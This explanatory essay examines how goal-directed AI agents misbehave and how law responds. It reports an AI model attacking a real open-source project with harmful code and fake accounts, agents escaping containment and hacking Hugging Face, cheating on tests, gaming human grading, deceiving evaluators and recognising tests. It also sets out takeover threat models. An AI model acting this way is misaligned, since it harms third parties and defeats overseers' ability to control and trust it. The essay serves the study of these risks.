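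A shortfall can have causes other than laziness. Developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 25 times. Poor planning could also lower the score, although the records suggest that the models could nearly always work out how to approach the task. The tests all used one simple block world, and the models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to assistants that work on software for days.

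A system doesn't need broad ability to be goal-directed. Stockfish would presumably score close to 1 at chess, since it uses its full search to choose every move. The formula covers only the goal given in the prompt, so a model with some other goal of its own would just appear weakly goal-directed.

### A useless key in a maze

A model can also fail at a goal it is pursuing because it has a mistaken picture of its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. They had it navigate mazes drawn in text. It chose a best move 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

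When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions. An observer who saw only the behaviour might conclude that the model wanted keys.

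They also trained a small separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed map was blurry, but it placed the model and the goal, on average, less than two steps from their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. This is only suggestive evidence that many of the errors came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal, because with only four possible moves, some wrong moves will fit an inaccurate map by chance. The researchers also could not reliably change the model's moves by altering the activity the probe reads, so they have not established that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

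### Twelve features of a situation

In both studies, the researchers told the model what to pursue. A team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined what leads models to take unauthorized actions. For *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), they ran 23 models through 11 invented scenarios and collected 628,653 samples. In one scenario, an AI assistant selects important messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI.

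The researchers varied 12 features of these scenarios independently. They call six of them strategic, because these should matter to an agent that is working out how to achieve a goal:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
- whether anyone threatens to replace or restrict the model
- whether people will review its actions
- whether misbehaving would actually work
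- whether its reasoning is private

The other six include instructions to avoid misconduct or act independently, the amount of irrelevant text, and the date.

Varying a scenario's features helps separate explanations that a single dramatic demonstration can't. If a model interferes with its own shutdown in one contrived scenario, it may generally tend to protect itself, or the scenario may be so leading that it could have made the model do almost anything. Researchers can remove only the threat and see whether the interference becomes less common. Järviniemi and colleagues compare odds rather than percentages, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%.

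Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the variation that the 12 features could explain, and for 30% to 70% in most models. This share did not clearly rise or fall as models became more capable. More capable models did react more strongly to conflicts between their goal and people's wishes, but possibly for a harmless reason. In the scenario with the largest effect, recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending an urgent email, which is a sensible response to a conflict.

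Whether misbehaving would work made little difference to the models' behavior. An agent that protects itself only as a means to its goal, as in the argument from instrumental convergence, has no reason to take a futile risk. Järviniemi and colleagues read the result as some evidence that models respond more to whatever stands out in the story than to the consequences of acting. That would fit the view of an assistant as a character that a network plays. The evidence is weak, though, because the scenarios often discussed threats and conflicts for several paragraphs but mentioned the chance of success more subtly, so the models may have missed it.

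Early versions of the scenarios usually produced no misconduct, so the researchers revised them until some appeared, using randomly chosen models and settings to avoid building in the result they sought. The absolute rates still mean little, and the effects might not carry over to ordinary use. The newest models in the study were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

### Cheating among models of similar ability

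If ability determined how a system behaves, equally capable models would cheat about equally often. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, allows a rough check. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach the goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

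| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, but Fable cheated about five times as often as Astra. Neon, another leading model, cheated ten times as often as Astra. All three have low rates compared with the bottom of the table, so ability may explain part of the pattern. A model that can finish a job honestly has less need for a shortcut, but greater ability also makes shortcuts easier to find, so it could raise or lower the overall rate of cheating.

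Training probably matters a lot. According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* provides more direct evidence. Researchers rewarded a model of the same class as Claude Opus on many realistic tasks that had exploitable flaws, and it learned to cheat.

Some models may also behave better because they recognize that they are being tested. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model can still detect signs of a test in a scenario it has never seen.

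How often a model cheats depends on its situation. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that METR, an independent evaluator, saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one set of tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated without any example to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate get away with cheating, 94% cheated. On a new problem, with no examples in view, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Seeing one example changed how often the agents cheated far more than it could have changed their ability.

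### The July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

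AISI then investigated how the model had understood its situation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the target.

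After about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked in every run with all 16. When the researchers also added a "DO NOT ATTACK" section to the summary, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they called an attack harmful. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in only three models when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

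Mythos 5 resembles the professor in Dung's example, who gives good moral advice without being moved by it. But models don't always give the right answer when asked. In separate AISI security tests, five leading models all cheated, and when asked afterwards, they said the cheating was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

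To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and examined their reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver harmful code | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
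| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same attack rate, but GPT-5.5 might well attack if attacking were easier. A count of attacks alone would not have shown this difference.

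Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also much more often raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Suspicion may instead have raised GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate above what it would be against a real project, because its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

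### Whether the attack needs a human-like motive

AISI gives a simple explanation for why Mythos 5 invented identities and pressed a stranger to accept harmful code: it was trying to complete the challenge. A person who did the same would probably be after money, revenge or status. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible within the rules. That doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the model also went beyond the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

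The details mostly fit AISI's account. The agents were all trying to solve the same challenge, which could explain why one left seemingly sociable public messages offering to work with others. No agent tried to break out of the isolated test environment or attack AISI's own systems, which a system that wanted freedom or power might have done. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). A genie in a story can grant a wish disastrously without any malice toward the wisher.

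Mythos 5's excuses look more human. It often insisted, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motivation was probably to complete the task, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

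People also talk themselves into convenient conclusions, so the model may have picked up the habit from human writing. But rewards for finished tasks could produce it too. If training sometimes rewards reasoning that concludes the model should carry on, but never reasoning that concludes it should stop, it will reinforce excuses for carrying on, even if the system has no feelings to protect.

A disposition to finish the task is therefore enough to explain the attack. It is a motive in the thin sense, like Stockfish's, but Mythos 5 had abilities broad enough to pursue it through other people. Researchers could test this explanation by simulating an attack and giving the model the solution to the challenge halfway through. If it then left the maintainer alone, the disposition to finish the task would account for its conduct, but if it kept pressuring the maintainer for rejecting its code, that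 would suggest something closer to a grudge.

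## How arguments about AI risk and laws use the distinction

When Claude Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project in July 2026, it combined broad abilities with a persistent effort to finish a task. The main argument that general AI is a distinct danger concerns far more capable systems with the same combination. The argument depends on several premises, but none of them is that the machine hates or fears anyone. Most proposals for safer designs or new laws are meant to make one of these premises false.

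### The risk argument, premise by premise

| Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A system can combine knowledge from many fields in one plan, and so find means its makers did not foresee. | Generality |
| The system's goals may differ from what people want. | Neither generality nor agency |
| The system may act on those goals over time, without waiting for instructions. | Agency |
| People may be unable to stop it before it does irreversible harm. | Neither, though both make it more likely |

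If all four are true of some system, it could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended.

Broad ability can let AI systems pursue a task in unforeseen ways, as one incident shows. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing. Stockfish could not do anything similar in a lost position, because it cannot represent anything outside the chessboard.

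Narrow systems can have the wrong goals too. A program that recommends videos may pursue clicks even when its users would be happier with something else. Agency and breadth can also occur separately. A Waymo robotaxi acts for hours in city traffic but can only drive. GPT-3 could write about almost anything, but it did nothing until someone gave it a prompt. People's ability to stop a system depends largely on how much access they have given it and how good their defences are. Breadth makes a system harder to stop because it may have many ways to reach the same result.

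A narrow system can still help to cause terrible harm. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment with a program that designs drug molecules. The program normally penalized toxicity, but the researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and some that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and the program could not have made them. The danger came from what a person might do with the list, so the program needed neither agency nor broad ability to be dangerous. The argument in the table is therefore a reason to worry about general agents in particular, but not a reason to consider narrow AI safe.

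### Yudkowsky and Soares on alien drives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would almost certainly have the wrong goals. Developers adjust a network's parameters until its behaviour scores well, but they do not choose the drives that produce the behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which gave people a taste for sweetness. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An observer who knew only what natural selection had rewarded would have found sucralose very hard to predict.

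The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), restates their argument roughly as follows:

1. Current techniques will give AIs a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most want is one that humans would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over and get the world it most wants.
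4. So if people build superintelligence this way, it will take over and leave nothing that humans value.

The orthogonality thesis is only that a superintelligence could have such goals. Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that training will produce them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with strange tastes is unlikely to be content with a small part of the world, because an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy. It could always use more matter and energy to satisfy such an open-ended preference a little better. Suppose an AI has 20 preferences, each with an independent 10% chance of being open-ended. The chance that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With a single preference, it would be only 10%, so the argument depends heavily on the AI having many preferences. Carlsmith points out that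 an AI might instead care about just one thing, such as its own version of reward, and he finds no strong argument against this in their book.

### Carlsmith on following instructions safely

Carlsmith doubts that AI drives will be as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Natural selection could not make people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently no human had a concept of genetic fitness. Language models learn about honesty and helpfulness from human text before anyone trains them as assistants, so later training can build on these concepts. He thinks understanding a concept early makes it more likely to shape the model's motives, although a model can understand honesty without being honest.

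He also thinks many people who worry about AI use evidence selectively. They treat the strange behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that alignment is hard, but they don't treat the lack of more such incidents as a sign that it is easy. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly been trying to complete a task, following a goal in the prompt or playing a recognizable character. He had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal of its own. AISI later explained that the model in the Mythos 5 attack was trying to complete its challenge, which fits this pattern.

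His main reply would apply even if the drives were alien. An AI with complete control over the future would need almost perfect values, because it would take any flaw in them to an extreme. Even human-like motives could be disastrous in such an AI if they had small flaws. But developers can aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and he thinks this approach would leave room for many more mistakes.

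Such an AI would judge its actions directly, rather than only by their results. An AI that wanted to maximize its total obedience over the years would have a reason to refuse an order to shut down, since it cannot obey orders while it is off. Carlsmith's preferred AI would consider only whether its present action follows the instructions, so it would shut down. He compares this to a person who will not lie now, even if telling the truth will lead them to tell five lies later.

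An AI would not need human feelings about obedience to be safe. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make on specially altered pictures, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use. Similarly, an AI with odd motives could be safe if it behaved well in every dangerous situation it actually met.

Carlsmith also objects that one open-ended drive does not guarantee an attempt at takeover. The AI might dislike the actions involved, fear the consequences of failure, or already be satisfied with what its operators allow. Suppose it would gain 5 units of value from seizing power, counts the required lying and disobedience as a loss of 3, and would lose another 10 if the attempt failed. If success is 99% certain, an attempt is worth 0.99 × 5 − 3 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.85, so the AI tries. If success is only 60% likely, an attempt is worth 0.6 × 5 − 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −4, so it doesn't.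 If its aversion to lying and disobedience were twice as strong, it wouldn't try even at 99%.

He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that an AI would lose almost nothing by attempting a takeover. This may be true of a vastly superior intelligence, but he is mainly concerned with less powerful systems that could help people make later ones safe. Developers can restrict what those systems are able to do and also try to shape their motives.

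Another of Yudkowsky's objections resembles Omohundro's argument about the driver who goes in circles. He expects powerful agents to behave as if they were maximizing one consistent utility function, and an agent that refuses to lie today even if this leads it to tell five lies tomorrow does not behave this way. Carlsmith replies that such an agent can still have consistent preferences at each moment, and that any disadvantage of changing them over time may be too small to matter. This seems right as a reply to the theorem, but he accepts that the problem has a more practical version. The law will sometimes be an obstacle to an AI that has to make money legally, and the better the AI is at making money, the more ways around the law it will find.

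### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith considers it quite plausible that AI motives are alien and will stay that way or become more so in stronger systems. He also accepts that pursuing slightly wrong long-term values to an extreme would lead to a nearly worthless world. He disagrees that developers have to build AIs that pursue such values.

He concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue real-world results over years, which gives those AIs at least some reason to seek power. They might also obey the letter of a prohibition while defeating its purpose. For example, an AI forbidden to lie could mislead people with carefully chosen true statements. Alien motives make this worse because they make it harder to predict how the AI will understand a rule in a new situation. His reply also offers no extra protection against an AI that only pretends to have good motives during training.

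He therefore calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs to turn down opportunities for power when they are smarter than humans and have strange drives. If people have to do this with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

In AISI's experiment, a "DO NOT ATTACK" note stopped Mythos 5 in most runs, while evidence that its target was a real person did not. This supports the idea that a rule about actions can restrain a model when knowledge of the consequences does not. But the model still attacked in 12% of the runs with the note, which would be unacceptable for a system that could do irreversible harm.

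### Christiano on learning to game the grading

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In November 2026 he gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto, hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), both men warned that reinforcement learning from human feedback is only a temporary fix. It rewards models for getting a high score, which is different from helping people, and models are learning to game the grading.

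Suppose a model cannot solve a programming problem. If it admits this, raters give it 3 points out of 10. If it writes a program that only seems to work, four raters in five miss the fault and give it 9 points, while the fifth notices and gives it 1. The deceptive answer earns 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 points on average, so training makes deception more likely even though no rater wanted it.

This is a simpler route to the wrong goals than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because it does not require a complicated mix of strange drives. A model whose only goal was a high score would be alien in one sense, but people could easily understand that goal. Hinton made a general point close to the orthogonality thesis when he said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things.

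Christiano also warned that models can notice when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (reported by Gibbs, 2026, in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This weakens Carlsmith's case for drawing comfort from good behaviour. Good behaviour in ordinary use, with no sign of a test, is better evidence than good behaviour in an obvious evaluation.

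In his first lecture, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth, and that even a US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He puts the chance at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development, but thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high if they did.

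If such a takeover requires all four premises in the table, each would need a probability of about 84%, given the ones before it, for the total to reach 50%. Current systems already largely meet the premises about breadth and agency. The premise that people would be unable to stop the system is the hardest to assess. According to Gibbs, Christiano argues that an AI could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting goals against each other, and create confusion about whether an AI, a government or a technology company was responsible for what was happening. A system would need broad knowledge of politics and people to do this.

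There is now plenty of evidence that models game their grading, but much less that this will lead to a takeover within three years. The large differences between models in Gray Swan's tests suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating, unless some of the better models cheated less only because they recognized the tests. The volunteer whom Mythos 5 pressured also refused its code. Neither fact is very reassuring about a system much better than current models at persuading people and hiding its actions.

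### Scientist AI, or knowledge without goals

Some researchers want to keep AI's broad abilities but remove its independent goals. Drexler's services would do this by giving each system a limited task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, which would know about many subjects but would only explain and predict. The paper describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and restrict the other two.

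Scientist AI would have two main parts. A world model would produce theories that explain the available data, and an inference system would use those theories to answer questions. It would consider many theories, weighted by how probable they are, instead of relying on the single best one. AIXI weighs its hypotheses about the world in a similar way, but Scientist AI would not then choose actions for reward.

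Unlike an ordinary language model, it would also not imitate people. It would treat a piece of human writing as evidence and try to explain why someone produced it, rather than continue the text. Bengio has compared it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to help with research and to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose an agent proposes deleting a large file to free up storage. Scientist AI assigns a 90% probability to the theory that nobody needs the file, in which case deletion has a 1% chance of causing harm. It assigns the other 10% to the theory that another team is using the file, in which case the chance is 80%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80% = 8.9%. If the operators allow only actions with a risk below 5%, the software blocks the deletion. A checker that considered only the most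 likely theory would have estimated the risk at 1% and allowed the deletion.

The most obvious difficulty is that users want AI to do things for them. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that agents will beat systems that only give advice, because agents can act without waiting for a person and can become more intelligent by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run. The market has largely moved toward agents. Anthropic advertises Claude Fable 5.2 for software projects that run for days, and a company that sold only careful predictions would lose that business.

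A customer could also turn a predictor into an agent by connecting it to a program that acts on its answers, as in Armstrong's argument about oracles. The combined system would have a goal even though Scientist AI itself would not. Using Scientist AI as a check on agents avoids part of the commercial problem, since companies could keep selling their agents. They would still have to accept delays and having some harmless actions blocked by mistake.

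Carlsmith suggests that demand for agents may be less dangerous than it seems. Customers may want an AI that works towards results over several years, but there is no strong commercial reason to build one that wants to control the galaxies forever. An AI could work towards a long-term result simply because its instructions require it, and stop when they change. He also thinks that AIs concerned only with the short term could do a lot of useful work, including monitoring other AIs. This middle position is reasonable, but it depends on developers being able to make a long-running agent put its instructions ahead of the result it is working towards.

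### "Significant generality" in the EU AI Act

Legislators need a definition that companies and courts can apply. A US Senate bill on AI and national defence, introduced in July 2025, defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill contrasts this with narrow AI designed for specific domains. Like many academic definitions, the bill's definition of AGI does not specify which tasks count.

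The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special rules for general-purpose AI models. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". Models used only for research or prototyping before release are exempt.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rough numerical test for applying this wording. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech, only play chess or only model the weather is not general-purpose, even if its training passed that threshold.

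A common estimate of a language model's training operations is 6 × parameters × training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, above the threshold. Gato had about 1.2 billion parameters and learned 604 tasks with only around 4 × 10²¹ operations. AlphaGo Zero, by outside estimates, used more than 10²³ to learn one game. Computing power alone is therefore a poor measure of breadth, which is why the guidelines also consider what a model can produce and how many kinds of task it can do.

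The EU AI Act has a higher category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce those risks. It presumes a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The category is mainly about how capable a model is. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy, access to tools and ability to learn new tasks when deciding whether to include it.

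In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker objected that the relation between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better training methods can make a small model more capable than an older, larger one. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds as a first filter, since developers can measure computing power easily and estimate it before training begins. These points are compatible, because a threshold can help regulators find models that deserve a closer look without showing which ones are dangerous.

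The EU AI Act covers narrow systems because it also regulates AI by use. A program that only sorts job applications can count as high-risk because of how it may affect applicants.

### The US bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not passed. Their stated aim was to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control" (Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Under the bill, violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

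The summary that Sanders and Casar released as *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* early that month covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording could apply to existing models. The bill they introduced three weeks later covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). This threshold is still much lower than Bostrom's for superintelligence, and closer to what many researchers call AGI. It also depends on whether "human" means an average person or an expert.

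The bill's other definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet this definition without being better than people at most things.

The bill would also ban systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and self-modification.

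| Rule | What triggers it | What it mainly regulates |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | A wide range of tasks, with 10²³ operations as an indication | Breadth |
| EU: systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Power, in broad models |
| US bill: superintelligence | Beating humans in most domains or tasks | Breadth and power |
| US bill: superintelligence | Being able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Power and the ability to act |
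| US bill: precursors | Any one of six traits | Particular dangerous abilities |
| US bill: temporary pause | 10²⁵ operations or more in training | Power, measured indirectly |

The list of precursors has little to do with breadth. The drug-design program that proposed nerve agents would not count as general-purpose in the EU, but it could fall under the US bill because it can help design chemical weapons. A poker program that bluffs might count as able to deceive humans, although few people would call it a step towards superintelligence. The AI research trait seems better chosen, since even a system that did only AI research could help build a much more general one.

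Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill bans systems for what they might do and would already outlaw leading models. The bill's sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement" (AI repeatedly designing better AI). Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement.

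Others object that a ban would sacrifice useful advances. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF (2026), called a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and says the bill would not pause all AI. But the prohibition on precursors could easily cover the models most useful for research, because the skills that help a scientist design a medicine overlap with those that help someone design a poison. Some people who share the sponsors' fears have not endorsed the bill either. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

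### Why the legal tests concern ability

None of the triggers in the table depends on a system's motives. Sanders and Casar would have a new federal agency remove the "capability" to subvert shutdown commands, although a tendency to subvert them is at least as important. An agent that can run commands on a computer may well be able to disable a shutdown program, whether or not it ever would. A ban on models that can hack would cover both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, although Mythos 5 often attacked in AISI's simulations and Opus 5.5 never did.

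Regulators still have good reasons to regulate ability. Researchers can show that a model can hack by having it do so, but they cannot prove good intentions that way, especially if the model recognizes tests. Motives can also change quickly. Emergent misalignment appeared after training on a few thousand examples, so someone who stole a well-behaved model could make it behave badly without teaching it new skills.

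The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, published in 2025, goes somewhat further. Under the code, developers of models with systemic risk should consider a model's propensities, including power-seeking and harmful resistance to changes in its goals, as well as its capabilities. Such a rule could distinguish Opus 5.5 from Mythos 5, but only if testers can create situations that the models do not recognize as tests.
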